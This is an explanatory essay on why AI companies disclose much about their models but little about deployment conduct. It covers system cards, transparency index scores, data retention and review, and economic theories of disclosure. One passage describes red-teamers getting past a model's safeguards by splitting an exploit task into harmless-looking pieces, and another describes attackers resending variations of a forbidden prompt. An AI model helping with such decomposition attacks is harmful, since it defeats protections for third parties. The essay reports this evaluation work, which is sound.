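# Why AI companies can be open about their models and closed about how they deploy them

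## The model, the product and the company's conduct

An AI language model is a very large file of numbers, called weights or parameters, that a computer uses to turn one piece of text into another. Almost nobody uses a model on its own. A chatbot or coding assistant combines it with standing instructions (the system prompt, which users rarely see), filters that block certain questions and answers, tools such as web search, and settings that can change from week to week. The served system is this whole package as a user encounters it on a given day.

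AI companies publish a good deal about their models. A major release usually comes with a system card, the developer's own report on the model's capabilities, risks, tests and safeguards. A shorter report of this kind is called a model card. Some companies also release a model's parameters as open weights, which anyone can download and run. All of this is artifact disclosure, meaning disclosure about the thing the company made. Deployment conduct is what the company does with the model in use, including whom it supplies and on what terms, what it monitors, whom it bans, how it advertises and what it changes after launch. Companies tend to disclose less about their conduct, though some disclose much more than others, and disclosure about models also has large gaps.

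Does harm depend mainly on the model or on the company's conduct? If conduct matters, how could anyone outside the company check it?

### What the published documents reveal

*Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) extended the practice of documenting datasets to trained models, because people were discovering systematic errors only after a model was in use. For example, Joy Buolamwini, a graduate student at MIT, found that commercial face recognition systems failed to detect her face. The paper proposed the model card, a record of one or two pages under nine headings, with test results broken down by group (such as age, race and sex) and a statement of what the model was and wasn't for. The list of out-of-scope uses borrowed from the warning labels on food and toys.

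Mitchell and colleagues drew up two sample model cards, one for a model that detected smiles in photographs and one for a model that detected toxic comments. Each model did a single job, so describing the model came close to describing the product. That is much less true of a general-purpose model that thousands of companies build on. The original proposal also allowed for some secrecy. They wrote that the card should not oblige anyone to reveal proprietary training techniques, and accepted that details of the training data might be impossible to provide.

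Today's cards are far longer and cover some aspects of deployment. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, dated September 1, has more than 200 pages and covers biological and chemical risk, hacking ability, responses to harmful requests, the behaviour of agents, alignment, the model's possible welfare, and general capability. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has chapters on jailbreaks (attempts to talk a model out of its restrictions), health questions, hallucinations, and how OpenAI uses the model internally. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) adds a change log and sections on safeguards.

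Cards also leave out much about the model. *Behold Mythos!*, a news report on the launch of the earlier Mythos 5 and Fable 5, lists parameter count, architecture, training data and training methods as undisclosed. Cards don't follow a common format either. *AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) examined five leading developers' documents and 100 cards from Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, and found usage information under 97 different headings. It adds that developers rarely update the documents when a model changes.

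An evaluation, the main component of a card, consists of a fixed set of tasks, a way of running the model on them and a scoring rule. The score is hard to interpret if readers don't know how the model was run. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) pooled roughly 102,000 published results on 5,816 models. For 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric, the published record lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test. For 98.2% of the pairings of model and benchmark, only one party had reported a result. Where several organisations had reported on the same metric, their scores differed by more than the paper's 5% threshold about half the time.

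Open weights let outsiders test a model themselves instead of relying on the developer's claims. But the weights do not include the system prompt, filters or monitoring in the developer's own products, and the developer cannot see what people do with the weights once they have downloaded them.

### One set of weights, two products

Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 have identical weights and differ only in safeguards and access. Anyone can use Fable, which blocks certain requests in biology and cybersecurity. Mythos relaxes some of those blocks for organisations and individuals that Anthropic has vetted. Anthropic kept this arrangement for the next version, as *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains.

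The September card also includes a small experiment on how much the product around a model affects its safety. Anthropic sent the model harmful requests in seven languages across 16 policy areas and counted the share of responses that did not facilitate the harm. The share was 94.67% through the API (the programming interface that software developers use) with no system prompt, and 99.53% on claude.ai, Anthropic's own chat product, with a near-final version of its system prompt. The failure rate fell from about 5.3% to 0.5%, roughly elevenfold, with no change to the weights. Refusals of harmless requests also rose slightly, from none to 0.34%.

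The ranking of models changed too. Fable 5.1 scored worst of the five Claude models in the comparison without a system prompt, but on claude.ai it came within a hundredth of a percentage point of the best. Someone choosing the safest model from only the first set of results would have rejected it.

Anthropic graded the answers strictly, and many of those it failed discouraged drug use but still gave procedural detail. The test measured responses to prepared prompts rather than harm to anyone. It also left out the real-time probes and offline monitoring that Anthropic runs in production, so neither figure describes the full deployed system. Still, a few paragraphs of instructions changed the result by more than the gap between the highest and lowest of the five models, and most companies that build on Claude write their own instructions.

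### The path of one request

Suppose a tenant asks an advice app about an eviction notice. The app's maker built it on Fable 5.1 and buys access to the model through Amazon Bedrock, a service that Amazon's cloud business, AWS, uses to sell access to many companies' models. Anthropic is the developer, AWS is the distributor, and the app's maker is the deployer. One company can hold all three roles, as Anthropic does on claude.ai.

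The first decisions are made before the tenant uses the app. The app's maker has to follow AWS's terms and Anthropic's usage policy, which sets out who may use a model and for what. AWS tells public-sector customers that developers' policies restrict uses such as surveillance and predictive policing. It says some of these restrictions are absolute, but customers can be exempted from others through an approval or exception process. The published policy therefore doesn't always include all the terms that apply to a customer.

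When the tenant presses send, the question goes to the app maker's server. Software there adds a system prompt, perhaps with an instruction to discuss only housing law, and may attach documents or keep a log. It then sends the question, the prompt and any documents to AWS.

According to AWS's *Data retention*, customers choose how much storage and review of their traffic to permit. AWS checks this setting first, and Fable 5.1 works only for customers who accept possible human review. A stricter setting produces an error. AWS also runs automated checks for abuse. According to its *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, AWS may block images that appear to show child sexual abuse and report them to the authorities.

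The model runs in an account that AWS owns and that AWS says model developers cannot enter. Anthropic's real-time classifiers, small programs that flag or block dangerous exchanges, still apply to all traffic, according to Anthropic's *Covered Models*. A safeguard can also change which model replies. After releasing Fable 5 in June 2026, Anthropic revised the model's card to describe a safeguard, concerning work on advanced language models, that routes the request to an Opus model.

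The answer returns through AWS to the app, which may filter or reformat it before the tenant sees it. AWS normally keeps copies of the question and answer for up to 30 days. Software scans the copies, and an AWS employee may read any that it flags. Anthropic requires this review as a condition of access but does not receive the content.

If the app's maker had bought directly from Anthropic, Anthropic would hold the copies instead. Under its *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, a small group of approved staff could read them, typically after an automated flag. Anthropic keeps copies because some misuse is visible only across many requests. For instance, an attacker may send hundreds of slight variations of one forbidden prompt, hoping that one gets through.

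Some customers are exempt from retention. AWS and the developer decide on exemptions together, for each account and model. Anthropic also lets the makers of certain products built on Claude offer the exemption to their own business customers, on terms agreed with Anthropic. Whether anyone keeps the tenant's question can therefore depend on an agreement the tenant doesn't know about.

If the traffic looks abusive, AWS may email the account holder with questions and suspend access if the answers are unsatisfactory or never come. Microsoft, which distributes OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud, usually lets customers explain or fix the problem before suspending access, except in severe or recurring cases. Both companies sanction the app's maker, who must decide what to do about the individual user. Neither AWS nor Anthropic says in this documentation whether AWS tells Anthropic what its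 reviewers find.

| Decision | Who takes it | Does a system card normally cover it? |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions to the model | The app's maker | No; at most the card reports tests with the developer's own prompt |
| Filters | Developer, distributor and app's maker, each for its own | The developer's filters, often with test results |
| Logging, retention and human review | Distributor or developer, depending on the route; the app's maker for its own logs | Rarely |
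| Contract terms and exceptions | The companies on each side of the contract | Usually only a pointer to the usage policy |
| Warnings and suspensions | Whoever controls the account | Rarely |

Anthropic's September card fits the pattern. It describes the usage policy in one sentence, with a link, and has no chapter on retention, contracts or sanctions. Much of the information that concerns customers is public, but it is in help pages and technical manuals, which companies can rewrite without releasing a new model. Earlier AWS documentation described a setting, compulsory for certain models, that let Bedrock share customers' data with the models' developers. AWS now calls that setting a legacy one and says it shares no content with developers, a change that didn't require retraining a model.

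### Policy, application and effect

Someone who read all these documents would know the companies' policies but not what the companies do. A company can publish a usage policy and enforce it strictly, patchily or not at all. To show that it applies the policy, it would need records of how many accounts it suspended, for which violations, and how many suspensions it reversed on appeal. Showing that the policy works is harder, because that requires some estimate of the misuse that slipped through or moved elsewhere. A company might ban a hundred thousand accounts and achieve very little if the same people came back the next day under new names.

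Mavračić (2025), in *Policy Cards*, uses "policy drift" to mean a gap between documented obligations and the configuration a company actually runs. He argues that model and system cards cannot close this gap, because they describe how a system was built and tested but don't set binding rules for its operation. He proposes attaching a machine-readable rulebook to each deployed agent and keeping logs to show compliance. Drift can be harmless, as when a Bedrock customer who still has the old data-sharing setting has granted a permission that, by AWS's account, nobody uses. But AWS announced that difference itself, and an outsider would have had no obvious way to find it.

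System cards contain some evidence of how well safeguards work, mostly from before release. For the September card, the testing company Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours and more than 6,500 requests trying to get Fable 5.1, with its safeguards on, to help exploit known software flaws. It never got a working exploit from Fable alone. In ten sessions, the testers broke the task into pieces that each looked harmless, and in four of those they produced an exploit with the help of a second, weaker model. Anthropic expects that weaker models could do about as well unaided. These results are decent evidence about the filters, but the monitoring of stored traffic is meant to connect separate requests, and an outsider can learn little from the tests about whether it would have detected the same people after launch.

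Evidence may also exist without being public. Private disclosure means information that a company gives only to a regulator, a customer or a chosen evaluator. Anthropic says it logs every time staff access retained conversations, and that the reviewers cannot alter the log. This policy statement is public, but the log would be the evidence that the policy is applied, and only eligible organisations can obtain audit logs of access. The September card links to a redacted version of Anthropic's August risk report. Redaction can protect customers or keep dangerous details from people who would misuse them, so a private record isn't necessarily suspicious. A customer with access logs may learn more than any public document would show, but only about its own data.

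## How much companies disclose about each layer

The system cards described so far come from Anthropic and OpenAI, which report more about risk than most of their competitors. The best source on the industry as a whole is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers from Stanford and other US universities have compiled since 2023. (A foundation model is a general-purpose model that many products can build on.) The third edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025), scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no questions about what they make public. The average score was 40.69.

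In July 2026, this edition was still the latest on the project's results page, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM). The scores apply to each company's flagship model as of May 2025, such as OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 4. Both companies have since replaced those models, so the scores reflect practice in 2025 and can't be used to judge the cards of autumn 2026.

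### How the scoring works

Wan and colleagues call each question an indicator and sort the indicators into three domains. The 34 upstream indicators cover what goes into a model, such as training data, the people who label it, computing power and energy. The 30 model indicators cover the model's design, capabilities, risks, safeguards and release. The 36 downstream indicators cover who uses the model, for what, under which rules, and how the company deals with problems. Downstream disclosure therefore roughly matches disclosure about how companies deploy their models, although some deployment topics, such as terms of use and distribution channels, count as model indicators.

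Every indicator is worth one point, so a company gains as much by publishing how much water it used in training as by publishing incidents of misuse. The breakdown of a company's score is therefore more informative than the total.

Wan and colleagues contacted 23 companies. Seven wrote their own reports, answering each indicator. The researchers compiled reports for six more from public documents, because they thought companies like Anthropic, DeepSeek and xAI were too important to leave out. Most of the rest declined, including Apple, Microsoft and Nvidia. One company said it didn't see itself as an AI developer, and another said its team was too busy.

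Two researchers independently scored each of the 1,300 company-indicator pairs. They agreed on 89.4% and settled the other 138 by discussion. Companies then had a week to respond, and their corrections and additions helped raise the average score by almost 10 points.

High agreement means that two trained people can apply the criteria in the same way, but the line between yes and no may still be poorly placed, and it is sometimes thin. For example, one indicator covers how a company acquires training data. According to Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report*, OpenAI listed public information from the internet, information it reaches through partners, and information that users, trainers and researchers provide or generate. It got no point because the scorers found the exact methods unclear. According to Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report*, Anthropic gave a similar list that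 included a web crawler, paid contractors and users who had opted in, and it got the point. Neither company named its main data sources or said how much data came from each.

A company can also earn a point without having the information, usually just by saying that another firm holds it and naming that firm. It can generally earn the point when a contract forbids disclosure too, as long as it is clear about the obligation. It doesn't earn the point by calling the information proprietary, which is the answer Anthropic gave on 27 indicators.

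### Published rules and unpublished use

Total scores ranged from 95 for IBM to 14 for xAI and the image company Midjourney. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI scored between 31 and 46. The three top scorers, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, sell mainly to other businesses. This weakens the reason one company gave for declining to take part, which was that this kind of transparency doesn't suit enterprise-focused firms.

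Companies earned on average 9.2 of the 34 upstream points (27%), 13.8 of the 30 model points (46%) and 17.8 of the 36 downstream points (49%). These scores don't fit a simple pattern of openness about models and secrecy about deployment, which should give the model domain the highest score.

Companies scored highest on the downstream layer because they publish rules and guidance. They averaged 75% on downstream mitigations, meaning the safeguards and advice they offer people who build on the model. They averaged 69% on usage policies and 67% on policies for how the model should behave. They averaged only 43% on post-deployment monitoring, 29% on impact, and 25% on usage data.

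Companies earned 71% of the available points on the 14 indicators for mitigations, usage policy and model behaviour combined, and 33% on the 19 for usage, impact and monitoring. They earned 37% on the model indicators, excluding those on release. So companies were only slightly more open about their models than about what happened in use, and far more open about their rules than about either.

Usage policy scores are split in the same way. All 13 companies state who may use their model and for what, which earns each of them two of the five points. Companies earned 49% of the points on the other three indicators, which cover how they enforce the policy, how often they enforce it, and whether the rules vary by region. Anthropic was the only company to earn all three of those points, and Meta earned none.

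Release, which averaged 69%, looks similar. Every company publishes its terms of use and a change log. Companies need these documents anyway to sell a product or defend themselves in court, so the high scores are weak evidence that they are willing to publish anything inconvenient.

Disclosure about the model was also patchy. Twelve of the 13 companies published results from capability tests, but only AI21 Labs and IBM released the code and prompts needed to repeat them. No company disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the test questions. A model that has seen the questions in training can score well without the ability being tested, so this omission weakens all the published results.

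Companies reported risk results much less often than capability results. Only AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI tested for risks before release and reported the results at launch, and companies scored an average of 32% on the risk indicators. Three companies published evidence on whether their safeguards worked. Most prominent developers therefore did not publish the kind of system card that Anthropic and OpenAI issue, with extensive risk testing.

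Companies averaged 15% on data properties, which cover the size, languages and subject matter of the training data and access to it. Eight companies scored zero. Most companies reveal very little about how they made their models, so they can be called open only about the finished model and its test scores.

No company gave detailed statistics on how much people used its flagship model. The impact indicators cover the main products built on a model, how many people use them, and the largest corporate customers and government contracts. These are ordinary commercial facts, and several would help an outsider work out where a failure could do damage.

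### Four companies compared

Companies' disclosure habits differ widely, which the averages don't show. The table gives the share of available points that each of four companies earned. Each group has only four to seven indicators, so a single point moves a score by 14 to 25 percentage points.

| Group of indicators | OpenAI (o3) | DeepSeek (R1) | Anthropic (Claude 4) | IBM (Granite 3.3) | Average of 13 |
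|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data properties | 0% | 20% | 0% | 100% | 15% |
| Model information | 0% | 75% | 25% | 100% | 38% |
| Risks | 60% | 20% | 60% | 100% | 32% |
| Model mitigations | 80% | 20% | 80% | 80% | 37% |
| Usage policy | 60% | 60% | 100% | 80% | 69% |
| Usage data | 20% | 0% | 60% | 80% | 25% |
| Impact | 14% | 0% | 29% | 86% | 29% |
| Post-deployment monitoring | 71% | 0% | 57% | 100% | 43% |
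| **Total score** | **35** | **32** | **46** | **95** | **41** |

OpenAI comes closest to being open about its model but closed about its conduct. It reported a good deal about risks and safeguards but little about usage or impact. Its one point for usage data was for its policy on keeping and deleting data, so it earned none for disclosing how much people used o3, where, or for what.

OpenAI doesn't fit the contrast neatly, because it scored zero on basic information about the model and 71% on monitoring. Part of the monitoring score covers arrangements for outsiders, such as rewards for finding flaws and a procedure for reporting them. A company can do well on these and still publish little about the problems it finds.

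OpenAI's account of its enforcement also became less detailed. For the 2024 Index, OpenAI drew on the GPT-4 system card, which described review by people and automated systems, followed by warnings, suspensions and bans. The corresponding passage from the o3 card described only the model's ability to refuse to call the image generator if a prompt might break OpenAI's policies. OpenAI may still have enforced its rules just as strictly in both years.

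DeepSeek, a Chinese company that released its model as open weights, scored well on model information and disclosed parts of its computing that OpenAI and Anthropic did not. But it scored zero on all 24 indicators for usage data, impact, monitoring and downstream mitigations.

The open weights explain some of this, since DeepSeek can't observe how people use downloaded copies. But it can observe how they use its mobile app and API. Language may also explain some of the zeros. Wan and colleagues had a Chinese speaker do an extra search, but they acknowledge that they may still have missed documents. They also acknowledge that Chinese companies may deal with their government in ways the Index doesn't capture.

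Releasing a model's weights doesn't commit a company to disclosing anything else, and DeepSeek isn't the only open-weight developer that discloses little. Alibaba, another Chinese developer, got the same result as DeepSeek on 88 of the 100 indicators. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Meta averaged about 30 points, well below the mean for all 13 companies. The five open-weight developers outscored the eight closed ones on average, but only because IBM and AI21 Labs scored so well.

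Anthropic and OpenAI received the same result on 85 indicators, including identical scores for risks and safeguards. They differ mostly on use. Anthropic has published an analysis of a million consumer conversations and studies of the economic tasks people do with Claude, and Wan and colleagues call it a leader on usage data. It still earned only two of the seven impact points. OpenAI scored higher than Anthropic on only two indicators, its bug bounty and its policy on data retention.

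IBM scored highly on every layer and earned every upstream point. It evidently can sell models and disclose a great deal about them, so commercial pressure doesn't make secrecy unavoidable. It is less clear whether a frontier company could do the same. IBM put the total cost of its Granite 3 8B model at $10 million, while developers disclose the least about computing power for the models that outside estimates suggest used the most.

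IBM's scores for use also need careful interpretation. IBM and Writer both say they lack important information about how their customers use their models, and such admissions can earn points. This probably helps explain how Writer scored 100% on usage data in a year when nobody published detailed usage figures. IBM's 80% score doesn't mean that the public has 80% of the facts about how people use Granite. Almost all of IBM's answers also follow the format of the researchers' sample answers. The Stanford institute that houses the Index has partnerships with IBM and Google. Wan and colleagues declare these partnerships and say they did not affect the scoring.

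### Whether transparency fell

The mean score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024 and then dropped to about 41. The evidence for a decline in transparency is more mixed than this drop suggests, although Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI) titled its 2025 announcement *Transparency in AI is on the Decline*.

The test changed a great deal between the two years. Of the 100 indicators, 55 were new and only nine stayed the same. Wan and colleagues also deliberately made scoring stricter. A company could previously get a point for a vague description of what its model could do, but in 2025 it had to list the capabilities it had specifically trained for. Four companies were new to the test, and most of them scored badly. Stanford CRFM also reports that 30% of the companies it approached agreed to write a report, down from 74%.

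But some of the decline is real. Of the nine companies that took part in both years, seven lost points. Mistral fell from 55 to 18, Meta from 60 to 31 and OpenAI from 49 to 35, while IBM and Writer rose sharply. Changes to the test can't explain why OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its computing provider in 2024 and named no provider in 2025, or why Meta issued no technical report for Llama 4. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) also reports a decline, but it probably relies on the same scores and so isn't independent evidence. Several large companies seem to have become less open, though the 17-point drop probably exaggerates the change.

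Scores also depend on who wrote the report. The seven companies that wrote their own averaged 54 points, against 25 for the six whose reports the researchers compiled. A company writing its own report can disclose facts for the first time, but the companies that declined may also be more secretive in general. Wan and colleagues checked this with six indicators that depend on something already public, such as a change log or open weights. Companies that wrote reports scored 4.6 out of 6 on these, and the others 3.5. This smaller gap suggests that answering the questions accounts for a good part of the overall difference, though not all of it.

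Some zeros may only mean that nobody found the right page. For the six companies that sent no report, the researchers built an AI agent to search for information alongside them. For each company, it found extra material on 3 to 14 downstream indicators but on at most one upstream indicator. As the tenant's question showed, facts about deployment are more scattered than facts about training, which tend to be in a few long documents that people read well.

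The Index's more basic limit is that it measures what companies disclose rather than what they do, so a company earns the point for publishing an enforcement procedure whether or not it follows the procedure. Independent grades of the companies' safety practices would help address this limit.

The closest thing to that is the *AI Safety Index* (2025) from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from advanced technology. It gave Anthropic and OpenAI a C+, Google DeepMind a C, DeepSeek a D and Alibaba a D-. Anthropic, OpenAI, DeepSeek and Alibaba come in the same order in both rankings. This is only weak support, because the safety grades depend partly on what companies disclose about their risk assessments. The rankings also differ on xAI, which tied for last on transparency but came just ahead of DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba on safety.

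### Progress since 2025 and the move to private channels

Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings companies together with academics and civil-society groups, has looked specifically at what companies report after they release a model. Its *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) assesses 13 providers, based on more than 150 papers, articles, websites and reports. Nine of the providers are also in Stanford's Index. *Report on foundation model impacts released* (Smith, 2026) names the other four as the Allen Institute for AI, Cohere, Microsoft and Stability AI. The review therefore covers three companies that had turned down the Index or never replied to it.

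The review covers four practices, which the researchers divided into 19 specific activities. Companies can share information about usage, for example by country, industry or purpose. They can carry out or support research into effects on society, including jobs and the environment. They can report incidents and violations of their policies, and they can publish summaries of what users tell them. For each practice, Partnership on AI rated the leading companies' progress separately from that of the rest.

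| Practice | Progress by leading companies | Progress by the rest |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing usage information | Significant | Limited or moderate |
| Research on effects on society | Moderate | Moderate |
| Reporting incidents and policy violations | Moderate | Limited |
| Sharing user feedback | Moderate | Moderate |

The double rating in the first row is Partnership on AI's own inconsistency, since it gives "limited" in one table and "moderate" in another.

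These ratings describe change over a year from a low starting point, so a company that made "significant" progress could still be well short of full disclosure. In the first review, Pratt and Tanjaya's *Documenting the Impacts of Foundation Models* found little evidence that companies shared any usage information, with Anthropic as an early exception. Companies that controlled access to their models monitored for abuse, but few published even a summary of what they found. Most gave users some way to send feedback but seldom said what they had received or what they did about it.

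By 2026 the public had more information than ever about what people use AI for and how it might affect employment. Partnership on AI concludes that companies hosting their own services can study usage without compromising privacy, which weakens one common reason for publishing nothing. But the public still didn't know how common harms and serious incidents were. Companies voluntarily reported some security incidents but often overlooked broader harm to users. They also put more effort into collecting feedback about security flaws than about other safety problems.

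Child sexual abuse material is an exception. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* lists 126,597 reports to the US National Center for Missing & Exploited Children between January and June 2026. It also lists 620 government requests for user data other than content, 146 for content and 28 emergency requests. These figures describe conduct, so they're more informative than a statement that OpenAI prohibits abuse. But the number of reports doesn't show how common the abuse is, because a company can file more by looking harder or gaining users. Partnership on AI found that the prevalence of most other kinds of misuse remained unknown.

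Partnership on AI also found that companies increasingly share information in private, and that voluntary commitments and recent laws encourage this. Private disclosure usually doesn't help researchers or people affected by a product. It also makes transparency harder to measure. A company that stopped publishing its incidents but sent fuller reports to a regulator would lose points in Stanford's Index, even though the regulator would know more than before.

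## Why companies can disclose the model and withhold their conduct

Economists have long argued that gaps in disclosure shouldn't last. A company with good news will publish it. Customers will then suspect that silent companies have bad news, so companies with middling news will publish too, and eventually everyone will. Economists call this unravelling, and Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each proved a version of it in 1981. The argument explains fairly well why companies publish test scores, but it doesn't hold for much of what happens after launch.

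### Why silence should look bad

In the lecture slides *Module 4*, Jiang (2025) gives the example of a manager who wants to sell a firm for as much as possible. The firm is worth somewhere between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. The manager knows the value and can prove it or say nothing, but cannot lie.

If every manager said nothing, buyers would offer the average, 0.5, so managers of firms worth more than 0.5 would prove their firms' value. Buyers would then infer that the remaining firms were worth less than 0.5 and offer 0.25, and managers of firms worth between 0.25 and 0.5 would disclose too. The offer would fall to 0.125, and so on, until only the manager of a firm worth nothing had no reason to disclose.

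A single equation gives the same result. Let T be the value at which a manager does equally well by disclosing and by staying silent. Disclosing brings T, while staying silent brings T/2, the average value of the silent firms, whose values range from 0 to T. The two are equal only if T is 0.

For an AI company, the value could be the safety of its product, and the price could be its standing with customers and regulators. Jiang lists two conditions for unravelling: disclosure costs nothing, and outsiders know that the company has the information. Capability tests come close to meeting both, but a figure for harm among users, such as the share of users each month whose delusions a chatbot encouraged, meets neither.

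### When disclosure has a cost

Jovanovic (1982), in *Truthful Disclosure of Information*, and Verrecchia (1983) studied firms that bear a cost when they disclose information. The cost may be the expense of verifying the information or the losses when a competitor or regulator uses it.

A manager who discloses now gets the firm's value minus the cost c, while one who stays silent still gets the average value of the silent firms. These are equal at the threshold T, so T − c = T/2, which gives T = 2c. If disclosure costs 0.1, firms worth less than 0.2 stay silent. If it costs 0.3, the threshold rises to 0.6, so a silent firm may be worth more than the average of all firms, but buyers pay only 0.3 for it.

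Kevin Smith explains in *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8* that no firm discloses once disclosing costs 0.5 or more. Even the best firm would keep at most 0.5 after paying that cost, and buyers already pay 0.5 when every firm is silent.

A system card costs little to publish. The developer has to run many of the tests anyway to build the model, and good results help to sell it, so c may even be negative for capability scores. Publishing the harm figure is expensive because someone has to define what counts as a delusion, review a sample of conversations and defend the method. A plaintiff's lawyer may also quote the result in court.

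However, Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu (2026) show in *Random Disclosure Costs* that full disclosure can occur even with a moderate cost if the worst cases are bad enough. A company with a bad figure may then disclose it, despite the cost, to show that it isn't disastrous. AI companies might do this if the public came to believe that some chatbots were doing terrible damage.

More disclosure isn't always better. Jovanovic concluded that markets produce more of it than is good for society, and he found no support for requiring it. But he cautioned that his results seemed to depend on assuming that sellers can't misrepresent quality. His model is also about sales, whereas a chatbot can harm people who never bought anything.

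### When nobody knows whether the figure exists

Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold information even when releasing it wouldn't reduce the firm's future earnings. He argued that they can do so because outsiders may not know whether they have the information, and a manager who lacks it can't prove that.

Return to the firms worth between 0 and 1, with no cost of disclosure, and suppose that only half of the managers know what their firm is worth. Out of 100 firms, the 50 uninformed ones have to stay silent, and they are worth 0.5 on average. Informed firms worth less than T also stay silent. There are 50T of these, worth T/2 on average. The average value of all the silent firms is therefore

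(50 × 0.5 + 50T × T/2) / (50 + 50T).

At the threshold, this must equal T. Multiplying out gives T² + 2T − 1 = 0, so T is √2 − 1, or about 0.41. Buyers therefore face about 71 silent firms, including 50 that don't know their value and 21 that know it but would rather not reveal it.

Silence gets harder to excuse as more firms have the information, but only slowly. If p is the share of firms without it, the same algebra gives T = √p / (1 + √p). When 90% of firms are informed, informed firms worth less than about 0.24 stay silent. Even when 99% are informed, those worth less than about 0.09 stay silent.

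The two obstacles also add to each other. Bertomeu and colleagues give an equation that includes both. If half the firms are informed and disclosure costs 0.1, the threshold rises to about 0.52, so more than half of the informed firms stay silent.

The public knows that a developer has tested its model's capabilities, so a launch without any scores would look odd. Outsiders have a much harder time telling whether a company has measured harm among its users, so a company that measured it and disliked the result looks the same to them as one that never checked. Some companies say they can't see how customers use their models, and in some cases this is clearly true.

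Once a company has published a harm figure for one quarter, outsiders know it can produce one, and leaving it out the next quarter will look bad. A cautious company may therefore prefer never to publish the first one.

Outsiders can put pressure on a company by proving that the measurement exists. In Dye's later model, in *Investor Sophistication and Voluntary Disclosures*, firms withhold less as investors become more likely to know whether the firm has the information. A former employee could therefore add to that pressure by revealing that executives receive a weekly report on harm, even without revealing the numbers. Jiang adds that bad news from elsewhere, such as another company in the industry, makes firms more likely to release their own.

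Penalties for withholding information do not reliably increase disclosure. *Optimal disclosure decisions when there are penalties for nondisclosure* models a seller who owes damages to buyers for hiding an estimate of an asset's value. In this model, raising the damages or the chance of catching the seller leads to less disclosure, probably because buyers will pay more for an asset if they expect compensation when it disappoints. This may not apply to chatbots, because the person harmed may not be the customer.

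All these models leave out a company's ability to choose what to measure. In Dye's model, chance determines whether managers have information. But an AI company that expects a bad figure can decide not to commission a study and then truthfully say that it has no data.

Firms sometimes volunteer bad news, although the simplest models also predict that they never will. Kevin Smith suggests that managers may want a reputation for candour or fear lawsuits over late disclosure. Bertomeu and colleagues fitted their model to managers' earnings forecasts and found many negative surprises, as well as disclosure costs that varied widely between firms. That variation fits the AI industry, where some companies publish far more about misuse than others. A company that markets itself on safety may lose less by reporting a failure, or even gain from it.

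### How the two kinds of disclosure compare

The table compares a typical set of test results with a regular figure for harm among users.

| | Test results in a system card | A figure for harm among users |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | Low, since most of the tests already exist; one report per release | High, since staff must define the harm, review conversations and repeat the work |
| Marketing value | High for capabilities, lower for risks | Low, because even a good figure links the product to harm |
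| Liability | Results may show that the company knew of a weakness | Results may show that the company knew people were getting hurt |
| Who has to agree | Mainly the developer, plus any outside testers | Often the developer, the distributor and the deployer |
| How fast it dates | Slowly for the weights, faster for the served system | Quickly, because users, prompts and filters keep changing |

On every row, test results are easier to disclose. Consent may be the most underrated difference. The developer owns the model, so it can publish a benchmark score without anyone else's consent. In the earlier example of the tenant's question, AWS held the conversation, the app's maker knew the user, and Anthropic had built the model. Any of the three could hold up a figure that combined their data, and confidentiality terms may stop a willing company from publishing its part.

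Competition also affects the two kinds of disclosure differently. Kevin Smith points out that firms gladly announce good news that discourages competitors, such as a technical advance, but are wary of announcing good news that attracts them, such as strong demand for a product that others could also sell. A high benchmark score usually discourages competitors, while a breakdown of which industries use a model, and for what, attracts them because it could help them decide which market to enter.

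A company also can't be sure how people will interpret a figure about its conduct. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Silence is Safest* (2018) argues that firms have a reason to say nothing when they are unsure what an audience wants. If a company reports that it banned twice as many accounts as last year, one reader may see better enforcement and another may see a product that attracts criminals. With benchmark scores, everyone at least agrees that higher is better.

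### Policies that are separate from daily work

The economic models treat a company as one person who knows the facts and decides whether to reveal them. Sociologists suggest instead that the facts may never reach anyone who could publish them.

In *Institutionalized Organizations*, Meyer and Rowan (1977) argued that many organisations adopt formal structures because society expects them. The structures bring legitimacy and resources but may not suit the work, so organisations keep them separate from what people do each day. Sociologists call this decoupling. Meyer and Rowan observed that hospitals treat patients rather than cure them, and try to ignore information about cure rates. They didn't think this was necessarily fraud, because general rules often fit particular cases badly and staff who believe in the organisation find informal ways to make things work.

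The same could happen at an AI company. Customers and regulators can easily check whether it has a usage policy, a safety team and a system card, but not whether a reviewer with a long queue applies the policy as written. The company gets most of the credit just for having the policy, and studying the results closely could only put that credit at risk. In that case, the company has no harm figure to hide because nobody has compiled one. This makes Dye's problem worse, because the more companies lack a figure, the less suspicious it looks when a company that has one stays silent.

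*Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), a study of ethics workers at technology companies, describes two forms of decoupling. Either daily practice has little to do with the formal policy, or staff carry out the policy but it has little effect on outcomes. An ineffective policy is harder to spot from inside the company than an ignored one, because internal records would show staff following it.

*Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* (2026) presents an economic model that predicts "proxy compliance", in which companies produce visible signs of responsibility because these cost less than reducing harm and because enforcers can act only on what they can verify. The paper cites research on AI companies' voluntary commitments to the White House, which found that partial compliance was widespread and that companies reported progress through their marketing. This pattern is consistent with decoupling,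 but a shortage of time or staff could also explain it.

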